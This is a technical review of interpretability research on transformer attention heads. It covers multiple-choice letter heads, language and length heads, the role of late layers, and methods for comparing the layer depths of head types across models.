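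The team identified 45 components that together supply 80% of the direct support for the correct letter. Of these, 32 are heads, which the team sorted into four groups. The "correct letter heads" attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it. A second group attends to all the labels equally, and a third attends mostly to one fixed label. The team suspects that the fourth group amplifies information already in the residual stream, but it bases this partly on the heads' late position, so this classification cannot serve as evidence of what late heads do.

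To see what the correct letter heads match, the team split each query and key into its average, $\bar q$ or $\bar k$, and the deviation from it, $\delta_q$ or $\delta_k$:

$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \delta_q\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\delta_k + \delta_q\cdot\delta_k$$

Only the last two terms can favour one label over another, and in practice only the last one does. The heads therefore match a query that specifies a particular label to the key that specifies the same label, rather than detecting a general mark of correctness on the labels. Three dimensions of the query and key space are enough for this. The keys for the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries point towards the corners.

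The heads match partly on an item's place in the list. When the team replaced A to D with random letters, the three-dimensional version recovered between a third and a half of the loss, so the match also depends on the letters themselves. With numbers as labels, the heads contributed almost nothing, though Chinchilla also did badly on those questions.

The correct letter heads thus perform a formatting step by matching content. Their queries depend on heads such as L24H18, which attend to the text of the correct option and pass information about it to the end of the prompt. The correct letter head with the largest direct effect, L40H62, is only halfway through the model's layers.

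Later work confirms that choosing an option and naming its letter are partly separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes to read the answer from the residual stream of two open models. They reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options. Just after the last option, probes in the middle layers still identified the right option's place but not its new letter. At the tokens just before the answer, probes in late layers identified the letter but not the place. Because the probes read the residual stream, they do not show which heads attach the letter.

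The evidence on heads is more mixed. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) inserted activations from a prompt with a different correct letter into Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. Inserting the output of layer 24 changed the answer, mainly because of a single head. When the labels were unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A to D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the letters in the prompt only at layer 29. This late switch is one of the clearest signs of a formatting step near the output.

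*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four heads that consistently single out one option's label in Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that also reads images. How strongly they do so depends on the set of labels, as in Chinchilla. By contrast, the "decision heads" in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) attend mainly to the text of the options and resemble L24H18 more than they resemble the correct letter heads. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a head that seemed to select answers turned out to copy many kinds of relevant content.

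Late heads can also respond to one particular answer. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, a 2026 study of spatial questions, describes heads in layers 23 and 26 that attend to the chosen answer among the candidates, and a later head that attends to the word "unknown" instead. The later head's special attention disappeared when the prompt replaced "unknown" with an unrelated word for cases that could not be decided, so the head seems to respond to the word's meaning rather than its function in the answer format.

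### Heads that set the language or the length

The most direct evidence for formatting heads comes from heads that set the language of the answer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. They asked for the shape of a coloured marker in English, German, French or Chinese, then inserted head outputs from a question in another language. Inserting the outputs of sixteen heads changed the language of the answer in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. On photographs, replacing these heads' outputs with their English averages turned 96.5% of the non-English answers into English. The last feed-forward networks then combine the language with the concept to produce the word.

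Heads in nearly the same layers retrieve the answer's content. In another task, the model was given an image of a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and had to name the letter inside a given shape. Lower layers determine which panel is meant, and 32 "gaze heads" then read the letter from it. Replacing only these heads' queries with those from a run with a different target panel made the model read that other panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads.

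The gaze heads match the panel's position in the image, which lower layers found by matching the panel's shape. They resemble the heads in the last stage of the ABA puzzles in Llama-3-70B, which find a token by its computed role. The letter itself was not determined at the end of the prompt until about layer 30 of 36.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked separately for heads that handle the target language and heads that preserve meaning in whole-sentence translation. They found the language heads by giving a model example translations into several languages, then replacing one head's output with its output from a prompt that used a consistent target language. They found the meaning heads using examples that paired source sentences with unrelated sentences in the right language. The two groups were mostly different heads.

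In Gemma-3-12B, ablating the top 1% of language heads left the model unable to keep to the target language when it translated from English. When it translated into English, it still wrote in English, which suggests that English is the default and these heads override it.

Language heads occur in middle layers as well as late ones. Lasnier's team compared its results for Llama-2-7B with earlier work that had identified heads important for translating English into Chinese. Four of those heads, in layers 12, 14, 16 and 30, qualified as language heads. The head that the earlier work ranked first is in the last layer, and it had almost no effect in the new test. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) describes one head in layer 29 of Gemma-2-9B that contributes strongly to language-specific features.

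| Model and function | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B, strongest correct letter head | 40 of 80 | about 0.5 |
| Olmo 7B Instruct, choice of option | 24 | 0.77 |
| Olmo 7B Instruct, switch to unusual letters | 29 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B, language heads | 12, 14, 16, 30 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, language heads | 19 to 35 | 0.54 to 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, gaze heads | 19 to 34 | 0.54 to 0.97 |

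The length of an answer is also part of its format. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three heads in layer 18 that read the requested length from the prompt as the model writes a sentence. One is most active early in the sentence, one around the middle and one at the end. Their combined output peaks just before the target length, whatever that length is. These heads help control the output's format, but they depend on information in one part of the prompt.

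The name "language head" describes what a head writes, and neither of the two main studies establishes what determines where these heads attend. They could find the language by matching content in the prompt, so a head could both format the output and match content.

### How much do late layers refine a prediction?

Measurements of whole layers support a late output stage more strongly than studies of individual heads do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* compares the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply around the middle of the model, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. From the middle onwards, the most likely next tokens at each layer also become increasingly similar to the model's final predictions.

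The study then skipped single layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed but still changed the prediction at the current position. Skipping one of these layers only at earlier positions hardly changed later predictions, except for some layers at the very top. Late layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction rather than prepare information for later tokens.

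Late heads may still read earlier tokens, because skipping late layers at an earlier position does not remove what lower layers wrote there. A more relevant test is to replace the residual vector of one token at a time with an uninformative average. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing this in the second half of the model had little effect on the answers to an arithmetic question and a two-step factual question. Those answers apparently depended little on late heads reading the question. The gaze heads show that other tasks can depend on late reading.

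Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models do part of the formatting before they choose an answer. They used a tuned lens to follow the predictions of four models through the layers. In multiple-choice questions, the valid letters rose to the top of the predictions within the first half of the model, and the model chose among them later. The same happened with "positive" and "negative" in sentiment questions.

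To check this without the lens, the team inserted activations from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. When they did this in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they did it after the point where the valid options had reached the top, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The late switch to Q, Z, R and X in Olmo suggests that this order holds for familiar labels but not always for unusual ones.

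None of these measurements separates formatting from content matching within a layer. A head like L10H7 refines a prediction by matching it against the text. Some late heads do neither, such as the head in Gemma 7B's last layer that uses fast RoPE pairs to make each token attend to itself.

### Why direct effects favour late heads

Wang's and Lieberum's teams both began their searches with heads that affect the output directly. If $o_h$ is a head's output, $u_y$ the direction for the correct letter $y$ and $\sigma$ the scale of the final normalisation, the score used for Chinchilla is

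$$\text{direct}(h) = \frac{o_h\cdot u_y}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c\,\in\,\{A,B,C,D\}} \frac{o_h\cdot u_c}{\sigma}$$

Like logit-contribution scoring, this score favours late heads because it leaves out anything a head achieves through later layers.

Another problem appears in a hypothetical multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C. One head passes information about which option is correct to a later head, which raises the score for C. A third head raises the scores for all four letters so that the model answers with a letter.

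| Head | Added to A, B, C, D | Direct score | If removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right option | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | the model cannot choose |
| Raises the chosen letter | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 3 | the model cannot choose |
| Raises all letters | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | the model may not answer with a letter |

The score identifies only the second head. In Chinchilla, L24H18 corresponded to the first. Its total effect, measured by changing its output and recomputing all later layers, was far larger than its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues could not fully explain why.

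Olmo shows the same difference between methods. Wiegreffe and colleagues found the decisive change at layer 24 when they inserted activations, but the correct letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29 when they converted each layer's residual vector directly into predictions. Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens because middle layers can represent a prediction in directions the output weights do not use.

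The third head in the example is the kind that would format an answer, but the score subtracts the average over the four letters, which removes that head's effect. Lieberum's team chose this version to study how the model picks the right letter rather than why it answers with a letter at all. Similarly, Wang's team measured the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", and a head that raises both names equally does not change that difference. The lack of known formatting heads is therefore partly due to what these studies measured.

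Wiegreffe's team looked at the logits of all four letters. The feed-forward network at layer 29 of Olmo raised all of them without favouring the right one, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 separated the right letter from the rest.

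## How are layer profiles compared, and do they agree across models?

Layer profiles agree only loosely across models. Duplicate-token heads are in early layers in both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, but the depth of previous-token and induction heads varies much more. In one small model, the heads for a retrieval task were in the first layer after one training run and in the last three layers after five other runs. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers build the profiles.

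### From head scores to a profile

Researchers build a layer profile by scoring every head on a test, keeping the heads above a cut-off, converting their layers to relative depth, and summarising the result as a mean, a median or a curve. For example, layer 15 is at a relative depth of 0.60 in a 26-layer model and 0.48 in a 32-layer one.

| Model | Heads | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
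| GPT-2 small (12 layers) | 16 induction heads | 5 to 11 | 0.45 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | function-vector heads | 12 to 15 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 13 reader heads | 15 to 22 | 0.48 to 0.71 |

The first and last rows are the counts by Balogh and Oskin, and the Gemma range comes from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. All three ranges include depths of 0.48 to 0.60, but this overlap doesn't show that any one kind of head has a fixed depth, because each study selected heads by a different criterion. Balogh selected heads by where they attend, and Oskin by how well the places they attend to predict the model's next token. The Gemma heads qualified because their outputs restored correct answers.

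The cut-off matters as much as the test. Yin and Steinhardt's rule keeps the top 2% of heads, which is 3 of 144 in GPT-2 small and 20 of 1,024 in Mistral-7B. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues round up, which would give 21 for Mistral-7B. The rule keeps the same share of heads however many show the behaviour, so in GPT-2 small it would leave out at least 13 of Balogh's 16 induction heads.

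An average over three heads is also sensitive to changes in a single head. Replacing one head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small with one in layer 10 raises the mean relative depth by 0.15. The same change in relative depth would raise an average over 20 heads by only 0.02.

A fixed threshold avoids selecting a fixed share of heads, but the average layer of the selected heads then depends on the threshold. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* lists induction scores for twenty heads of GPT-2 small, and lowering the threshold steadily raises that average.

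| Lowest score kept | Heads added | Mean layer | Median layer | Mean relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | L5H5, L6H9, L7H10 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | L9H6, L9H9 | 7.2 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | L10H0, L10H6 | 8.0 | 9 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | L10H10 | 8.25 | 9 | 0.75 |

Lowering the threshold below 0.90 adds name movers and their backups. The list shows the effect of the threshold but is not a complete profile, because it contains only heads that ranked high on a different measure and omits other induction heads, such as L5H1.

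### Testing whether two groups differ in depth

A difference in average depth between two small groups of heads can arise by chance. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* with heads that GPT-2 Large uses in two-step questions. They were studying knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model. Edited models often output the new fact correctly but fail to use it in a longer chain of reasoning.

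One of their questions asks for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. The model has to get from Santos to Portugal and then to Portugal's head of state. The team replaced Santos with Lionel Messi, restored one head's output from the original run, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{changed}}}$$

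Here $m$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the changed one. The team computed the effect separately for the intermediate answer and the final answer, averaging over 100 questions.

Of the model's 720 heads, 54 had an effect of at least 0.01 on one of the two answers. Fourteen affected the intermediate answer more than twice as much as the final one, nine did the reverse, and 31 fell in between. The median layer was 23 (relative depth 0.66) for the group of 14 and 31 (relative depth 0.89) for the group of nine.

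The team checked this eight-layer gap with a permutation test. If the labels "intermediate" and "final" had nothing to do with depth, one could shuffle them among the 23 heads without changing the typical gap. The test does this many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with a gap of at least 8 layers}}{\text{number of shuffles}}$$

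The result was 0.016, so about one shuffle in 60 gave such a gap.

Group size limits what this test can detect. Suppose three intermediate heads are in layers 10, 12 and 14, and three final heads are in layers 20, 24 and 26. The groups do not overlap, and their medians differ by 12 layers. Four of the 20 ways to assign the labels give a gap that large, so $p$ is 0.2. With profiles that keep three heads per model, the test could miss even a complete separation between two kinds of head.

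The result for GPT-2 Large is reasonable evidence of a shift within that model, but the test leaves out the 31 heads in between, more than half of those with a measurable effect. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe a shift in depth rather than a clean separation. They also measured the intermediate effect on a separate prompt that contains only the first step, so the 14 heads help produce "Portugal" when it is the answer, but may not when it is one step in a longer chain. These results also don't show what determines where the heads attend.

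To draw the profile as a curve, the team used a kernel density estimate. Each of the $n$ heads in a group adds a bell-shaped bump centred on its layer $L_i$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n h\sqrt{2\pi}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-L_i)^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad h = 2.2 \text{ layers}$$

The width $h$ covers 0.06 of the depth of GPT-2 Large, but it would cover 0.20 of a 12-layer model and could merge separate groups. Comparisons between models of different depths should therefore define $h$ as a fraction of total depth. The team also scaled every curve to the same maximum height, so the curve for nine heads looks as substantial as the curve for 31.

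### One procedure across several small models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, applied the same tests to several models. The procedure starts with a measure that needs no label for what a head does. Xu records a head's output at the same point in many prompts and calculates how many directions the outputs span. If $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of these outputs, which measures their size along one direction, the participation ratio is

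$$\text{PR} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

A head that always writes along one direction has a PR of 1, and one whose outputs spread equally over four directions has a PR of 4. Xu sums PR over training, which favours heads whose output stays dependent on the prompt for a long time. A high total does not show what a head matches, so Xu again uses the ratio of a head's attention on a target to its average attention elsewhere, with the same cut-off of 50 for induction heads.

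| Model | Layers | Heads | Strongest previous-token head | Its ratio | Its relative depth | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | 144 | L6H9 | 27,776 | 0.55 | 5 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 144 | L3H2 | 81,792 | 0.27 | not given |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 384 | L5H2 | 23,634 | 0.22 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 128 | L3H5 | 98 million | 0.20 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 256 | L11H10 | 10,477 | 0.73 | 3 |
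| OLMoE | 16 | 256 | L8H10 | 5,178 | 0.53 | 4 |

The model in the first row has the same architecture as GPT-2 small but was trained separately, so its L6H9 is unrelated to GPT-2 small's L6H9, which is an induction head.

Xu observes that each of the first three models has a single near-perfect previous-token head, in a different layer each time. The ratio exaggerates how much this head stands out. The test text has 256 tokens, so a head that puts a share $a$ of its attention on the target has a ratio of

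$$r = \frac{a}{(1-a)/255}$$

A head that puts 90% of its attention on the previous token has a ratio of about 2,300, and one that puts 99% there has a ratio of about 25,000. The paper's formula divides by uniform attention, which would cap the ratio at 255, so the reported values must come from measured averages. By this conversion, the three strongest previous-token heads in OLMoE put about 95%, 90% and 89% of their attention on the previous token. Pythia 1B also has a second head with a ratio of over a million. So the pattern of one dominant head does not clearly extend to the larger models.

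A model's strongest previous-token head can come too late to supply most of its induction heads. In OLMo 1B, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 11 and the induction heads are in layers 2, 4 and 12, so it can supply only the last of them. Weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1 can supply the other two. A profile that plotted only the strongest head would place the previous-token step too late for most of this circuit.

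Induction is spread over more and weaker heads in Pythia 410M than in the 124M model. The strongest induction head in the 124M model has a ratio of 681, or roughly 73% of its attention, compared with 203, or roughly 44%, in Pythia 410M. This trend does not continue in the three larger models, which have only three or four induction heads each. One reason may be that Pythia 1B has only a third as many heads as Pythia 410M, despite having more parameters.

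Ablations suggest that the same threshold can capture the whole induction circuit in one model but only part of it in another. In Pythia 410M, removing three induction heads lowered accuracy on an induction test from 3.7% to 0.85%, and removing all 11 lowered it to zero. In OLMo 1B, removing the two strongest heads had the full effect. In Pythia 1B, accuracy reached zero only when Xu removed 11 heads, eight of which were below the threshold of 50.

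Giving each head a single label can also distort a profile. L11H14 in Pythia 410M attends most selectively to the first token, with a ratio of 287, but it also has a ratio of 124 for the induction target. Removing this head alone halved the model's induction accuracy. When Xu gave the 80 top-ranked heads just their strongest label, only one was labeled an induction head.

Xu also reports that a constant 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in the three smallest models. This count includes only heads from the highest-ranked fifth, 30 of 144 or 80 of 384, so it could never exceed 21%. A different count, based on how selectively heads attend to the induction target compared with random targets, gave about 18% in the two smaller Pythia models and between 4.7% and 27.3% in the three larger models.

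### Six training runs of the same model

Xu trained an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters using six different random seeds to test whether a head's layer is stable. The training text was short children's stories, some of which included a secret code and, later, a question about what it was. All six models learned to return the code.

In the first run, the participation ratio rose sharply in four heads of layer 0. In the other five runs, the heads with the strongest signal were in layers 5 to 7, at relative depths of 0.71 to 1. Removing the four layer 0 heads lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other heads in that layer had no effect. A layer 0 head can presumably find the code by token identity alone, because all the codes come from a fixed list of 512 words.

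The contrast may be smaller than the spectral signal suggests. In the second run, removing the four late heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the four heads in layer 0 that had mattered in the first run lowered it to 25.1%, although they had not stood out in the spectral signal. Xu concludes that the second model uses both groups. However, the control for this run removed random heads only from layers 6 and 7, so it does not rule out that removing any four heads from layer 0 would have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

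By contrast, the induction heads stayed in the same layers when the 124M model switched from one collection of web text to another during training. The same five heads, in layers 7 and 8, passed the induction threshold before and after the switch. This is only a mild test, because both collections are in English and the second phase was short.

### Ranking heads without choosing a task

All the profiles above except the initial spectral ranking depend on a chosen behaviour. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* instead ranks heads by how much their output differs from what the tokens in the text would lead one to expect. For a current token $s$ and an earlier token $t$, let $W_{st}$ be the head's average attention from $s$ to $t$ in texts that contain both, and $\mu_t$ the average vector that the head copies from $t$. If no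 token repeats in a text $X$, the predicted output is

$$\hat z_{sX} = \sum_{t\in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'\in X} W_{st'}}\;\mu_t$$

This prediction ignores word order. The team averages the actual and predicted outputs over all texts that end in the same token, then subtracts the part common to all tokens. A head's score is one minus the cosine similarity between the two resulting averages, averaged over tokens. A score near zero means that the head's average output can be predicted from which tokens are present.

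The twenty highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small are distributed as follows.

| Layers | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unclear |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | write information about position |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | |
| 5 to 8 | 7 | three perform induction, three move other content, one is unclear |
| 9 and 10 | 7 | five are name movers or backups, one moves the topic of the text, one is unclear |
| 11 | 0 | |

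The mean relative depth of these heads is 0.52, but five of them are in layers 1 and 2, with a gap above them. In those five, 90% to 99% of the variation in output for a given token lies in the directions that GPT-2 uses for position. One attends mostly to the previous token, one attends widely, and three attend to the start marker. Gemma cannot have heads of exactly this kind, because RoPE keeps absolute position out of the values.

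The table resembles the three-part picture, with position near the bottom, induction in the middle and name movers near the top. However, the ranking omits the heads that fit the picture worst. The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L0H5 score 0.001 and 0.003, while every head in the top twenty scores at least 0.246. Attention to a token identical to the current one is fully predictable from the tokens, so it does not raise a head's score. Previous-token heads also score low, because their average output depends on which words usually precede a given token. The ranking is stable, since two separate halves of the text share 18 of their top twenty heads, but it does not show how content matching varies with depth.

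The low end of the ranking is more useful for that purpose. When the team repeated random tokens, five of the fifteen lowest-scoring heads in Gemma-2-2B put a noticeable share of their attention on an earlier copy of the current token.

| Head | Attention to the earlier copy | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| L1H4 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| L3H2 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| L5H4 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| L0H1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| L6H0 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

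The duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 small cover nearly the same depth range, from 0 to 0.27. Gemma uses RoPE, so early token matching does not depend on learned position vectors. There could be more duplicate-token heads higher up, because the team lists these scores only for the lowest-ranked heads.

The depth of function-vector heads within a model depends on the rule used to select them. Across six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the usual function-vector score selects heads mainly in layers 12 to 15. Selecting the heads whose output on the task differs most from the mean-field prediction gives heads mainly in layers 6 to 9 (relative depths of 0.24 to 0.36). Only two or three of the ten selected heads are the same under both rules.

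Each set of heads did better on a different task. When the team added a set's combined average output to prompts without examples, the higher-layer heads produced the right capital city in 91% of cases and the lower-layer heads in 1%. For translation into French, the higher-layer heads were right in 0% of cases and the lower-layer heads in 38%. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the two rules agreed on four to seven heads out of ten.

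### Compressed keys and values

Architecture could also determine where heads form. Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced to save memory, compresses the residual vector at each position before the heads compute their keys and values. All heads in a layer share the compressed vector $c_j$, while position takes a separate route:

$$c_j = \operatorname{norm}(x_j W_D), \qquad k_j = \big[\,c_j W_K\,;\; \operatorname{RoPE}(x_j W_R)\,\big]$$

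The square brackets join the two parts of the key. *Through the Bottleneck* studies a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions, and its compressed vector has 128. In each key, 48 dimensions come from the compressed vector and 16 encode position.

All five induction heads the team detected are in layer 12, at a relative depth of 0.52. Most previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 5, though one of the strongest is in layer 10. The paper suggests that sharing a compressed vector makes it efficient to put all the induction heads in one layer.

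The evidence for this explanation is weak. Every layer has its own compressed vector, so induction heads could form in several layers. Four of the five induction heads in Xu's 124M model, which has no compression, are also in a single layer. The team did not train a comparable model with ordinary attention. The five heads have low scores, between 0.19 and 0.25, measured on 50 passages from children's stories. A cut-off of 0.3, which another study used on repeated random tokens, would leave no induction heads.

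The model separates content from position. Linear probes that read the compressed vector identified which of 16 position ranges a token was in only 13% to 22% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. At layer 12, probes identified the token itself 73.4% of the time from the compressed vector and 96.5% from the residual stream. Earlier evidence that token identity survives in higher layers came from BERT, and this result extends it to the middle of a model that predicts the next token. The stories' simple vocabulary probably makes the probes' task easier.

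The compressed vector preserves token identity better at some depths than at others. Its probe accuracy was 93.5% of the residual stream's in layer 0, 35.2% in layer 20 and 84.1% in the last layer. Matching identical tokens may therefore be harder in layer 20 than in the first or last layer.

### Copied and repeated layers

Kapl and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the way a model gets its layers affects its profile. They compared three models with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The ordinary model had all its layers from the start. The grown model began with four layers, and the team repeatedly copied its middle four, then let the copies train independently. The looped model had ten layers, then a block of eight applied twice, then ten more layers.

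The first two growth steps show where the copies of each original layer end up:

| Depth | Original layer from which each layer descends |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 12 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The same pattern continues to 36 layers, so a head from layer 2 has copies in layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 34. Two heads in layer 2 already had high induction scores before any copying. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the finished model started as copies of these two.

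Strong induction heads therefore recur every four layers, from the early layers into the later ones. If all nine copies of one head kept equal scores, their average layer would be 18, a relative depth of 0.51. A reader who saw only that average might think the copies were concentrated in the middle, although they would be spread evenly from 0.06 to 0.97.

In the looped model, high-scoring heads recur eight layers apart, once for each pass through the block. Both passes use the same weights, but the team counts each use separately because the input differs. All three models leave out RoPE in every fourth layer, but the ordinary model shows no comparable repetition, so leaving out RoPE can't by itself explain the interval of four in the grown model.

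The repeated heads also affect predictions. When Kapl and colleagues replaced the outputs of large numbers of induction heads with averages, the grown and looped models lost more accuracy on tasks with examples than the ordinary model did. Function-vector heads still mattered more for those tasks than induction heads did in all three models. They recur at the same intervals as induction heads but emerge later in training.

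### How many models and heads?

The grown, looped and compressed models were each trained only once, as were all of Xu's models except the 51-million-parameter one. Their profiles therefore cannot show how far the heads would move if the same team trained the model again. Xu's six runs show that heads can move far, but those runs used an artificial task and a model with only eight layers.

The profiles also contain few heads: five in the compressed model, 11 in Pythia 410M and 12 in each model that Kapl's team studied. More heads from one model would make its average more precise, but they would not replace further training runs or other model families. The heads in the grown model are not independent observations, since 10 of the 12 descend from two heads.

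The induction profiles considered here that give layer numbers come from models with at most 40 layers, the depth of the largest model in Olsson's study. For models with 64 or 80 layers, such as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B, the available depth measurements cover retrieval or particular tasks. They do not show whether induction heads in those models are mostly in the first half of the layers, as in Olsson's larger models, or spread across most of the layers, as in OLMo 1B.
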